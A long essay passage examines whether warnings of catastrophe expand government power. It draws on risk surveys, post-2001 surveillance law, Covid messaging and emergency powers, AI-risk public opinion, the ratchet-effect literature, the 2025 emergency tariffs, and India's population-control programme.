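Unlike some other experiments, *Updating Subjective Risks in the Presence of Conflicting Information* (Cameron, 2002) found that participants were not alarmist on average. It asked 608 economics students to forecast their region's average temperature for 2011–2020. The students then saw forecasts attributed to government scientists and to environmental groups, which varied across questionnaires, and could revise their own. They did not weigh the evidence as a statistician would, and when the outside forecasts were far apart, they tended to rely on what they had thought before.

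Cameron tested whether people overreact to outside information in general, not whether they favour the worse of two estimates. Her students were a convenience sample, and they had just seen a decade of real local temperatures. People who already have a number in mind may be harder to frighten than people hearing about an unfamiliar chemical.

### Trading liberty for safety

A person can believe a danger is large and still not want the government to have more power. After the attacks of September 2001, researchers could study how often people who saw a large danger also wanted the government to have more power.

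*Civil Liberties vs. Security* (Davis and Silver, 2004) analysed a national survey that began in November 2001 and asked people to choose between freedoms and security measures. The more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties, as Higgs would expect. Liberals were generally more protective of civil liberties than conservatives, but moved towards the conservative position when they felt highly threatened.

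People who distrusted the government were much less willing to give up liberties, however threatened they felt. African Americans were also much less willing than white or Latino respondents. Davis and Silver thought this might reflect both the struggle for civil rights and distrust of government power.

Surveys differed on whether most Americans would give up civil liberties for more security. Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002), a press release about the same research, reported that a majority would not, although 84% were very or somewhat concerned about another attack. KFF, a health-policy organisation, reported from its survey with National Public Radio and Harvard's Kennedy School that the "vast majority" would give up some civil liberties to fight terrorism.

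Both can be true, because people are more willing to give up "some" liberties when nobody says which than to let their own house be searched. The specific questions matter more for the claim that warnings expand government power, because a legislature has to pass a specific law.

Polls show that opinion could shift before 2001. *Negative Liberty* (Davis 2007) reproduces a question on whether the government should increase surveillance of citizens to reduce terrorism. In April 1995, the month of the Oklahoma City bombing, 38% supported it and 62% said it went too far. In July 1996, the month of the Atlanta Olympics bombing, support was 47%. Each poll had about 600 respondents, so the nine-point rise is unlikely to be chance, but most people still said no.

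According to an Independent Institute review, the share of Americans who trusted the government rose above 60% just after the September 11 attacks, the highest since 1966, but fell to about 30% by late 2004. The reviewer concluded that people will keep trading liberty for security only if they both feel threatened and trust the government. This limits Mencken's politician, who may lose the trust that made people accept his protection if his hobgoblins turn out to be imaginary.

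These surveys followed an actual attack, and they mostly show a correlation. People who felt more threatened may have differed in other ways from those who felt less threatened.

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed more than 370,000 people in 15 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic. Many were willing to sacrifice rights for better public health. People more exposed to health risks were more willing to do so, and poorer people were less willing. Attitudes also shifted when respondents received new information. This suggests, more strongly than a correlation would, that beliefs about the crisis affect support for restrictions.

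Willingness to accept restrictions fell gradually during the pandemic and then levelled off. But the link between worry and willingness hardly changed, so people who stayed worried in the later months were still likely to accept restrictions. This pattern fits Higgs's remark that fear depreciates. However, emergency rules are not repealed just because support for them falls, and some outlasted the mood in which governments introduced them.

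### The British argument over fear messaging

Evidence that officials set out to frighten people is usually hard to find, but there is some from Britain. On 22 March 2020, the day before the prime minister announced the first national lockdown, SPI-B, a group of behavioural scientists advising the government, submitted a paper on how to get people to keep their distance. The group noted that many people did not feel personally threatened, and recommended using "hard-hitting emotional messaging" to raise the sense of threat among the "complacent". It said messages should also tell people what they could do to reduce the danger.

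Dodsworth, Ahearne and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Three Rs of Fear Messaging in a Global Pandemic* that this was unethical and unsupported by research. Many of the "complacent" may have been young people who had correctly judged their own risk to be low. A 2013 review that SPI-B cited had advised against threatening messages in the mass media. A local campaign in Preston used the slogan "Don't kill Granny", which a child whose grandmother later died might long remember. Dodsworth had already published a book accusing the government of weaponising fear, which the paper declares as an interest.

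James Rubin, who chaired SPI-B, told the Covid-19 inquiry that the wording was unfortunate and pointed to other SPI-B papers that put more emphasis on education. He also said that many policymakers were enthusiastic about fear-based messaging and that SPI-B's attempts to counter this had little effect. The psychologist Stephen Reicher and colleagues replied that telling people about a danger helps if they also know how to protect themselves and have the means to do it.

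The episode confirms part of Mencken's picture, because government advisers did recommend alarming the public. But the danger was real, and the advisers wanted people to follow health advice, not to accept new laws. The messaging cannot explain the decision to lock down, which came a day after the paper. The critics' own evidence also fits poorly with the claim that fear expands government. Dodsworth and colleagues cite research in which very frightening messages changed behaviour no more than plain statements of the consequences did. If that holds for a pandemic, the campaign may have made people miserable without making them much more compliant.

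### Useful fear and libertarian panic

The argument so far assumes that frightened people judge badly, which the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule disputed in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003). They argued that fear can draw attention to a neglected danger and give people a reason to act. On this view, a public that accepts more surveillance after an attack may be correcting an earlier mistake. They also doubted that judges should second-guess the government in an emergency, since judges can be frightened too and usually know less about the threat.

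Panic and learning would both raise support for security after an attack, so a rise alone does not show panic. We can tell them apart by asking whether the response fits the danger. Californians who voted to repair their levees after Hurricane Katrina were reacting to a flood elsewhere, but their response fit the danger because their own levees were weak.

After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing 230 people, rumours of a bomb or a missile spread quickly. Kuran and Sunstein see signs that officials did not believe the rumours but felt unable to say so. Within months President Bill Clinton had approved new airport security measures costing taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year. Investigators later concluded that a fuel tank had exploded. The measures may have led to deaths if airport delays persuaded some travellers to drive, which is more dangerous than flying.

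Vermeule went further in *Libertarian Panics* (2005), arguing that if people can overreact to threats to their safety, the same mechanisms can make them overreact to threats to their liberty. A story about an innocent man on a watch list can be as vivid as one about a bomb. Someone who defends a security measure may face disapproval among people who value civil liberties. Vermeule's examples include the American colonists' belief before the Revolution that Britain was plotting to enslave them, and the outcry over the Patriot Act, the 2001 anti-terrorism law.

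The public-choice argument itself contains a catastrophe warning, "If we accept this rule, we will end in tyranny," and the writers and think tanks that issue it also have an incentive to attract readers and donors. That incentive doesn't make the warning false. Calling a protest a libertarian panic requires evidence that the security measure was justified, just as calling a warning a false alarm requires evidence that the danger was absent. When surveillance is secret, the public often has neither kind of evidence.

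### Warnings about AI

Warnings that advanced AI could cause human extinction are a cleaner test of the argument's first steps than Love Canal or the September 2001 attacks, because the predicted harm has not happened.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain and found that reading about existential risk from AI increased concern about catastrophe. It did not reduce concern about more immediate harms, although some critics of such warnings had feared it would.

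Warnings of extinction seem to be much worse at getting people to act. In a trial reported in March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms motivated people most and were set at 100 on an index. Job losses scored 58, damage to human relationships 38 and extinction 14, the lowest score. The index compares the messages with one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so they were not indifferent to the subject.

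Extinction did not come first, as it should have if fear simply increased with the size of the predicted disaster. The result fits Wiener's argument about catastrophes that nobody has lived through, since most people can picture a dry river or a higher electricity bill more easily than extinction.

Repeating the warning may not increase alarm much. The Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, reported that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years while warnings became more common. In a cascade, concern would have risen.

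General support for regulation is nevertheless high. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. But the question combined the two subjects, so someone worried about identity theft would have given the same answer as someone worried about extinction, and respondents didn't have to give anything up to say yes.

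Legislators pay more attention to people who turn up, and the AI issue that is filling town halls is data centre construction, which has little to do with catastrophe. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced systems, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. Around the same time, a petition with about 1,800 signatures helped to stop a proposed data centre in a Pennsylvania town. More than 800 American community groups now oppose such projects, mostly because of water, noise and electricity prices, and in May 2026 Gallup found that seven in ten Americans did not want a data centre nearby. The comparison makes the local campaigners look more effective than they are, because it is easier to block a building than to pass a national law.

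Even when a large majority supports a policy in polls, the legislature may not adopt it. Gilens and Page (2014) compared public opinion with what the US government did on nearly 1,800 policy questions. After accounting for the preferences of the wealthy and of organised interest groups, they found that average citizens' views had almost no independent effect. Other political scientists note that average and wealthy Americans usually want the same thing, which makes their influence hard to separate. But on AI, where the companies have thousands of registered lobbyists in Washington, 80% support in a poll is not a safe prediction of what Congress will do.

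Campaigners can also go to legislators directly. With a team of three, the advocacy group ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Most British voters were unmoved by the same argument at the time.

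## Whether emergency powers outlast the emergency

The argument that warnings expand government holds only if laws passed in alarm remain in force after people have calmed down. Economists have tested this repeatedly, mostly on wars, recessions and financial crises. Their results are mixed and depend a good deal on whether they measured government spending or what governments could order people to do.

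### The displacement effect

British government spending rose from 9% of gross national product in 1890 to 37% in 1955. Peacock and Wiseman showed in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961) that it peaked in 1900, 1918, 1943 and 1952, all years of war or preparation for war. After each world war it fell, then levelled off well above where it had been before the war.

In Peacock and Wiseman's explanation, voters want more public services than they are willing to pay for. In quiet times people's idea of a tolerable tax rate hardly changes, so spending can grow only about as fast as the economy. A war pushes taxes past that limit. When it ends, people have got used to paying the higher taxes, and the government can afford things it wanted before but did not dare to propose. Peacock and Wiseman, who remarked that getting a saddle onto a horse is harder than keeping it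 there, called this the displacement effect.

They also described an "inspection effect", in which a war draws attention to overlooked problems. The Napoleonic Wars revealed how little schooling poor Britons had. In the Second World War, bombing forced the government to replace the voluntary hospital services, which led to the National Health Service. In this part of the theory, people learn something about their country and want the government to act on it, and fear and greed have little to do with it.

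Peacock and Wiseman tested the idea by adjusting the figures for population growth and inflation, and by checking whether unemployment could explain the pattern. They then took out debt interest, war pensions and finally all defence spending, and the steps were still there. But they acknowledged that nobody can know what Britain would have spent without the wars. Support for welfare spending had been growing since at least 1906, and more of the people who would benefit from it were getting the vote. Peacock and Wiseman offered the displacement effect mainly to explain when spending rose, and did not claim that every upheaval leaves a lasting increase.

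### Higgs's ratchet, phase by phase

Higgs describes five phases in the size of government around a crisis. Government grows at its ordinary pace, expands suddenly, stays large while the crisis lasts, shrinks, and then resumes ordinary growth. He calls this a ratchet only if, after shrinking, government stays indefinitely larger than ordinary growth alone would have made it.

Suppose spending is 10% of output before a war, rises to 20% during it, and is back down to 13% ten years after the war began. Whether the war permanently added the extra three percentage points depends on how fast spending was already growing.

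| Earlier growth, points a year | Expected after ten years | Spending above the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3 points |
| 0.2 | 12% | 1 point |
| 0.3 | 13% | None |
| 0.5 | 15% | None (2 points below it) |

A short run of budgets would let us estimate the earlier growth only to within about 0.1 to 0.3 points a year, so the war may have added anywhere from nothing to two points. A gap can also close later. If earlier growth was 0.2 points a year and the government then held spending at 13%, spending would be back on its old path within five years.

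Higgs adds that even the ordinary growth of government might have been slower without crises, since wartime taxes may have accustomed people to the rates that later paid for the welfare state. That is possible, but it means a defender of the ratchet can always propose a lower baseline for growth without crises.

A government at war has to spend more, but Higgs argues that it also takes new authority because controls hide costs. For instance, it may draft soldiers when it could hire them. If an army needs a million men who would each enlist for $50,000 a year, hiring them costs $50 billion, and taxpayers will notice. If the government drafts them and pays each $20,000, the budget shows $20 billion. The soldiers bear the other $30 billion, which doesn't appear on anyone's tax bill. Price controls and orders to supply raw materials hide costs in much the same way.

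Higgs concedes that a very large war might cost more than any government could raise in taxes. He argues that the government must then value the war more than its citizens do. I expect many readers to object, and free riding is a good reason to, since people may badly want their country to win and still prefer that someone else fight.

### Why the retreat stops early

The usual explanation for why emergency powers and programmes outlast a crisis is that agencies and the people they serve defend their gains. Higgs accepts this but thinks it is incomplete. An ambitious politician can make a name by exposing waste, as Senator William Proxmire did with his Golden Fleece Awards, so if nobody attacks a programme, the most likely reason is that most voters don't mind it.

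Higgs thinks ideology plays the larger part in making emergency powers last. In a crisis, people learn what government control is like. Officials get better at running it, and some citizens build careers around it. Conservatives had predicted that one control would lead to another until freedom was gone. But during the Second World War, Americans saw the government decide who could have rubber and aluminium while churches stayed open and elections took place on time, and they became less afraid of the next control. On this account, a failed catastrophe warning from opponents of government control helped government to grow.

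Precedent, as well as ideology, helps emergency powers outlast the emergency. In 1931 President Herbert Hoover argued that the emergency powers used to win the First World War could also be used to fight the Depression. A year later Congress created the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, modelled on a wartime lending agency. By 1939, according to an essay published by FEE, a libertarian foundation, federal spending was 10% of national output and the government employed about 1.3 million people in regular jobs and 3.3 million in emergency work relief. The relief jobs did not last, though. The largest programme closed in 1943, when the war had made it unnecessary.

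If people learn from living through an emergency, as Higgs argues, they may tolerate a power afterwards because they have tried it and found it acceptable. A power that persists for that reason fits his ratchet, but it is hardly evidence that anyone exploited the public's fear.

### What the statistics show

The clearest ratchet in government spending comes from ordinary recessions, which involve little panic. *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending* (Hercowitz and Strawczynski, 2001) studied 22 mostly rich countries from 1975 to 1998. It estimated separately how the ratio of central government spending to GDP changed when a country's growth was above its average and when it was below.

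The ratio of government spending to GDP rose by about 1.77% for each percentage point of growth below average, but fell by only 0.74% for each point above. A country spending 30% of GDP would be spending about 30.3% after one year of growth a point below average and one year a point above. Spending rose from 27.4% of GDP in 1974 to 35.9% in 1998, and this ratchet accounted for only roughly two of those 8.5 points. When Hercowitz and Strawczynski estimated the ratchet country by country, it was positive in 16 of the 22 countries but statistically significant in only three, perhaps because each country had so few recessions.

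They suggest that interest groups resist cuts when tax revenue is plentiful. This is a public-choice explanation, but it doesn't depend on fear.

Studies of larger crises give the theory less support. *Crises and Government* (Young and Bologna, 2016) examined 70 countries between 1966 and 2010. It used a standard list of banking, currency, inflation and debt crises and measured the size and scope of government five and ten years later. Most effects were statistically insignificant. Inflation and currency crises led to less regulation over ten years. Countries that spent more years in crisis did have weaker legal systems and property rights after four decades, although bad institutions may also cause crises.

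The 2014 working paper *Crises and Government* (Bologna and Young) associated banking crises with smaller government and foreign debt crises with larger government, but neither result appears in the published abstract. A later book chapter, also called *Crises and government*, associated currency crises with larger government, more so after ten years than after five. Changes between drafts are normal, but because the notable result differs each time, I would not put much weight on any one type of crisis. The lack of a strong general effect is the more dependable finding, though a moderate effect could easily go undetected in data this noisy.

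Reformers often call crises an opportunity to shrink government, but financial crises were not followed by more market reform in a study of 70 countries from 1973 to 2006. *Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Onorato and colleagues, 2019) compared reforms in the five years from the start of a crisis with reforms at other times. After a crisis, democracies neither opened nor closed their economies. Autocracies reversed reforms in several sectors, apparently because rulers who feared losing power wanted to please established businesses.

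An average near zero could conceal governments moving in opposite directions. In *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, Bjørnskov and Rode (2019) studied 69 countries between 1975 and 2015 and found that slumps in growth led to larger increases in spending and regulation when the left was in office. They also found "some evidence" that such policies became permanent whoever governed next, a weaker claim than the "clear evidence" of ratchets in every policy area they had reported in a 2016 draft. According to a summary of another version, *And Yet It Grows. Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets* (2017), right-wing governments tended not to undo the expansion when they returned to power. These findings fit Higgs's emphasis on ideology at the start of a crisis better than his account of its end, when inertia seems to be enough to keep the policies in place.

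The evidence for Higgs's argument is strongest for war. *War and the growth of government* (O'Reilly and Powell, 2015) examined all wars from 1965 to 2010 and found that they permanently increased regulation but had no systematic effect on the size of government. Mancur Olson had suggested that war might instead reduce regulation by breaking up the interest groups that defend old rules. If O'Reilly and Powell are right, looking only at budgets would miss most of war's effect on government. But regulation fell after inflation crises in Young and Bologna's data, so "crisis" is probably too broad a category. The difference may arise because voters credit their government with surviving a war but blame it for inflation.

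### Sweden, and what counts as government

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a simpler objection, that governments can grow without a severe crisis. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild Depression, yet it built one of the largest governments in the developed world. Many Western governments were also growing before 1914, and many grew quickly in the 1970s after a calm and prosperous decade.

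In a 2014 exchange on the economics site Econlib, Bryan Caplan wrote that this argument had once changed his mind and that he had since checked the figures. Sweden stayed out of the fighting in the Second World War, but the war was still a crisis for the country, which armed itself heavily to stay neutral. Government's share of Sweden's national output rose by 25 percentage points during the war, compared with 35 in the United States.

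Cowen replied that this weakened Higgs's argument further, because Swedish spending returned to its long-run trend after the jump. Caplan, looking at the same chart, answered that the trend itself became steeper in the 1930s. One commenter pointed out that the answer depends on where the trend line starts, which is also the problem with the 13% example. Higgs commented only to object that the discussion had little to do with what he had written.

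American employment figures also suggest that crises explain only part of government growth. Hall and Yonk (2025), who defend Higgs, report in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* that the federal government grew from 1.9 million employees in 1950 to 3 million in 2024. The population more than doubled in that time, so there are now fewer federal employees per person. Local governments, which run schools and sewers rather than fight wars, grew from 3.5 million employees in 1955 to nearly 15 million.

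Warren Samuels, an economist who studied how law shapes markets, objected more fundamentally that Higgs's history depends on a particular ideological view of law and the economy, misjudges how far economic command and control extends, and neglects other explanations. For example, without rent control a landlord can raise the rent and have the courts evict a tenant who won't pay, while under rent control the tenant can ask the courts to stop the increase. The state is ready to use force in both cases, but on behalf of different people. Counting only rent control as "government" assumes that the landlord's rights came first.

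That point is fair for rent control, but it is weaker when the state gains a power for itself, such as searching private messages without a warrant.

Higgs generally replies to critics, as in his History News Network post, that spending figures miss changes in government's scope and authority. O'Reilly and Powell's result gives him some support. But he then has to show that the authority persisted in particular cases, and three recent cases have a long enough record to check.

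### Anti-terror powers after 2001

President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act on 26 October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. The act set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Some of the 14 were uncontroversial updates, such as one on seizing voicemail, but this is still a strong example of the ratchet Higgs described.

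Congress gave new end dates to the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and orders for business records. It also put an end date on a 2004 power to monitor "lone wolf" suspects. President Barack Obama signed a four-year renewal of all three in 2011. Two years later Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was using the business-records power to collect data on almost all Americans' phone calls. Congress banned such bulk collection in 2015. All three powers lapsed in March 2020, although the FBI could still use them in investigations already under way.

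A much more important power came in 2008, when Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It let intelligence agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

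Congress has renewed Section 702 several times, most recently for two years in 2024. A proposal to require warrants failed that year on a 212–212 tie in the House. Proton, which sells encrypted email and so has a commercial interest in the subject, says parties usually object to surveillance laws when out of power and defend them once they win an election.

The 2024 renewal did restrict the power. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* reports 56 changes. The FBI's searches for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although the 2025 figure was about a third higher than the year before. Recording only whether the statute still existed would miss this 94% fall in its most disputed use.

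In April 2026 Congress passed an extension of ten days and then another of 45, the second by 261 votes to 111 in the House (The Washington Times, 2026). The program lapsed on 12 June, for the first time since 2008, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026). Democratic support had collapsed after President Donald Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and loyalist, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. The threat had not obviously changed, but many legislators no longer trusted the people who would hold the power. Davis and Silver found much the same among voters in 2001.

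Collection continued after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force continue until they expire. A court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, so the agencies can carry on until 17 March 2027. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap.

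By November the country's top intelligence officials and the attorney general were asking Congress to restore the law, warning that delay put American lives at risk. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the new Congress took office. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but the matter was still undecided in late November. Glenn Gerstell, formerly the National Security Agency's top lawyer, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept a risk that Congress could easily avoid.

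Congress created the Transportation Security Administration in November 2001 to take over airport screening from private contractors, and gave it no end date. Passengers pay for part of it through a fee on each ticket. Since 2013 Congress has used some of that money to reduce the deficit, so abolishing the fee would increase the deficit. The agency has dropped individual rules, such as the requirement to take off shoes, which ended in 2025, but there is no serious prospect of Congress ending federal screening.

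### Covid-19 powers

The pandemic shows that emergency powers do not always last. Governments had rarely controlled daily life so closely in peacetime, yet most of the controls ended. England lifted its last domestic restrictions in February 2022, and most of the remaining temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired a month later. In the United States, the national emergency ended in April 2023 and the separate public health emergency ended in May.

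American courts ended some measures earlier. In August 2021 the Supreme Court blocked a federal ban on evictions, and in January 2022 it blocked a rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested.

State legislatures then went further, and by the end of 2021 more than half had passed laws limiting what health officials or governors could do in an emergency. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution so that a governor's emergency declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Kentucky limited many emergency orders to 30 days. Indiana required local health officers to get elected officials' approval for rules stricter than the state's.

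In these places, a health official facing a new epidemic would have less authority than in 2019, which is the reverse of a ratchet. Higgs allows that a crisis may teach people to dislike government control, but he expected crises usually to make people more accepting of it.

Not all of the new laws reduced government power. Montana prohibited employers from requiring vaccination, a law that was justified as protecting individuals from authority but gave the state more authority over businesses.

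Some pandemic measures outlasted the fear of Covid, usually because they had gained supporters with other reasons to keep them. In March 2020 federal officials used a public health law, known as Title 42, to expel migrants at the border without the usual asylum process. When the Biden administration tried to end the policy in 2022, a group of states persuaded a court to keep it in place, and it lasted until May 2023. By then many of its defenders opposed most other Covid restrictions. A relaxed rule let Medicare pay for more remote appointments. Doctors and patients came to like it, and Congress repeatedly extended it. In December 2024 the health secretary extended legal protection for makers and providers of Covid vaccines and treatments to the end of 2029.

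A few years appears to be too short a time to judge whether an emergency programme is permanent. In spring 2025, Hall and Yonk described research that treats continued federal funding of Covid vaccines as an emerging ratchet, because it went on after the emergency and after most people had stopped getting the shots. That August, the health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, the type used in most American Covid shots.

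The same caution applies to *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste*, a law-journal article on Covid and the ratcheting of regulation. It introduces useful data on the number of regulatory restrictions in each state, which predicts how strictly the state responded to the pandemic. But the data cover 2018 to 2020, so they can't show which rules still existed in 2023.

The Covid restrictions ended, but most of the laws that allowed them remain. England's lockdown orders relied on a 1984 public health act that is still in force. Once a government has used such a law, both it and its opponents know how to use it again.

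### National emergencies and the 2025 tariffs

American presidents can gain special powers by declaring a national emergency. In the 1970s a Senate committee found that four old emergencies were still in force, the earliest from 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 has not limited emergencies very well. President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, ten days after militants took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties kept renewing the emergency for decades. The relationship with Iran stayed hostile, so the renewals weren't unreasonable, but each one takes only a signature. Congress could originally end an emergency by a majority vote in both houses. A 1983 Supreme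 Court decision forced it to change the procedure, and the president can now veto a resolution to end an emergency. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the emergency continued until his successor ended it.

The law used to impose the tariffs of 2025 grew out of the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress passed in 1917 for use in the First World War. In 1933 Congress extended the act to peacetime emergencies so that President Franklin Roosevelt could keep the banks closed. Government lawyers later used it to defend the 10% surcharge that President Richard Nixon had put on imports in 1971. Congress thought this had gone too far, and in 1977 it confined the act to wartime and wrote a narrower law for peacetime, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Presidents used the new law for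 sanctions, but none used it to impose a tariff until 2025.

In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and claimed that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allowed him to impose tariffs in response (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The tariffs reached 25% on goods from Canada and Mexico and 145% on some goods from China, with a baseline of 10% for every trading partner, according to the American Society of International Law. The United States had run a trade deficit every year since 1976. A condition that old is an unusual kind of emergency, and there would have been no obvious day to declare it over.

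On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the Court reasoned that the statute lets a president "regulate" imports, but the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The justices were deciding what a president may do in an emergency, and claimed "no special competence" in economics or foreign affairs, as quoted in Padfield's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court’s Tariff Ruling* (2026).

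By the time of the ruling, the government had collected more than $130 billion from the tariffs. Within hours of the ruling, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under another law, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That law, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, caps the rate at 15% and the duration at 150 days unless Congress agrees to more. The president therefore lost an unlimited power to impose tariffs but continued to impose them under a limited one.

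### What makes a power last

These powers differed in who ran them, who profited from them and what it took to keep them alive.

| Power | Agency and beneficiaries | Needed to continue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport screening | A permanent agency, its staff and suppliers | Nothing | Continues |
| Patriot Act business-records orders | The FBI, which had other tools | A vote of Congress | Lapsed in 2020 |
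| Section 702 surveillance | Several agencies that rely on it heavily | A vote of Congress | Lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues under old orders |
| Stay-at-home orders | No dedicated agency, few beneficiaries | Repeated renewal by governors | Ended |
| Emergency over Iran | Officials who run sanctions | The president's signature each year | Renewed for decades |
| Tariffs under IEEPA | Customs officials and protected producers | The president's signature each year, until a court intervened | Struck down, partly replaced |

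An emergency power is more likely to last if a permanent agency administers it, because the agency's staff will defend the power as part of their jobs, while the people who object to it have other work. The staff also gain expertise that makes the power easier to use. Some new agencies do close, as those running the work-relief programmes of the 1930s did, but Congress rarely abolishes one while the danger that justified it is still conceivable.

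The beneficiaries of a policy can resist its repeal even when they seem to make no special profit from it. Suppose a tariff raises a factory's earnings by $10 million a year, and the owner sells the factory for $100 million more than it would be worth without the tariff. The buyer earns an ordinary 10% on the extra money. If Congress removes the tariff, the buyer loses the $100 million, even though the gain went to the original owner, so the buyer will fight hard to keep the tariff. Economists call this a transitional gains trap, and *And Yet It Grows* offers it as one reason why governments do not reverse crisis policies. Organised losers can push the other way. Learning Resources, an educational toy company that imports much of what it sells, is the named plaintiff in the tariff case.

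An end date matters mainly because it changes who has to act. If each vote to renew a power has a 90% chance of passing, a power that needs a vote every two years has about a 35% chance of surviving for twenty (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The Iran emergency had an end date every year, but the president could renew it alone and had no reason to give up a power. Some scholars and legislators therefore favour sunset clauses that require a vote.

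Powers probably end sooner when people notice the burden, as Higgs's argument about hidden costs implies. Everyone under a stay-at-home order knew what they had given up, while few people know whether the FBI has searched their email. But airport security screening has lasted for 25 years even though its queues are very visible. Six powers are too few to separate these influences, and these six may not be typical because they are all well known.

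A power may also last because it works. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702, which would be a good reason to keep it. But outsiders cannot check how much of that material mattered, or whether agencies could have got it with individual court orders. The people who use the power are best placed to judge this, but they would also be the least likely to recommend giving it up.

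## Warnings followed by coercion: overpopulation, the missile gap and Iraq's weapons

The surveillance powers of 2001 followed a real attack, but in three other cases governments acted on a forecast or a secret estimate and the predicted disaster never arrived. The overpopulation scare of the 1960s and 1970s was followed by forced sterilisation, the "missile gap" of the late 1950s by a nuclear build-up, and the claims about Iraqi weapons in 2002 and 2003 by an invasion. If warnings expand government, these cases should show it, but it is hard to tell how much of the expansion the warnings caused.

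### What the population forecasts said

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich declared that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere killed a few million people that decade, and war or bad government caused much of the starvation. Ehrlich also thought India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. By then India had added well over 150 million people, and new varieties of wheat and rice had made it nearly self-sufficient in grain.

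It was reasonable to worry about famine in India, because the monsoon had failed in 1965 and 1966 and the country depended heavily on American wheat. But India harvested a record wheat crop the year the book was published, so it was unreasonable to be certain that famine would come.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) was more careful. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business people. According to Marketplace's (2010) summary, it forecast that the earth would reach its limits within a century, by 2072, if consumption and population kept growing at the same high rates. Population growth has since slowed, so that condition no longer holds. World population was growing by about 2.1% a year in the late 1960s. At that rate it would have risen from 3.5 billion in 1968 to nearly 12 billion by 2026, but the actual figure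 is about 8.3 billion. Critics are therefore unfair to list the book with Ehrlich's as a failed prophecy, though a government that read it as an unconditional forecast was also mistaken.

Officials were alarmed before either book appeared. *Seeing Beyond the State* (Connelly, 2006) describes a December 1958 meeting of the US National Security Council at which President Dwight Eisenhower said they had neglected the most serious problem of poor countries, "exploding population growths".

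### India's sterilisation drive

In 1951 India announced a state programme to limit births, the world's first according to Pelras and Renk's *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (2022). Foreign money and advice helped it grow, as the historian Gyan Prakash recounts in *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*, an extract from his 2018 book. In 1955 the Ford Foundation's representative in Delhi won over a reluctant health minister by offering her expert consultants. He had already arranged for John D. Rockefeller III to pay them personally, so that they would not seem to represent a foundation. The programme's budget rose from nearly 50 million rupees in one five-year plan to 270 million in the next. President Lyndon Johnson used food aid as leverage, and the World Bank provided $66 million, according to Madhyamam's *The Muslim village that bore West-funded forced sterilisation during Emergency*.

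In 1966 India's central government began giving states 30 rupees for each vasectomy. Sterilisations rose fastest where crops had failed, because hungry people had the operation for the money. The next year a new minister, the demographer Sripati Chandrasekhar, proposed compulsory sterilisation for every man with more than three children, but the cabinet refused. Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed India to go ahead and offered helicopters and surgical instruments, and he called it coercion in a good cause.

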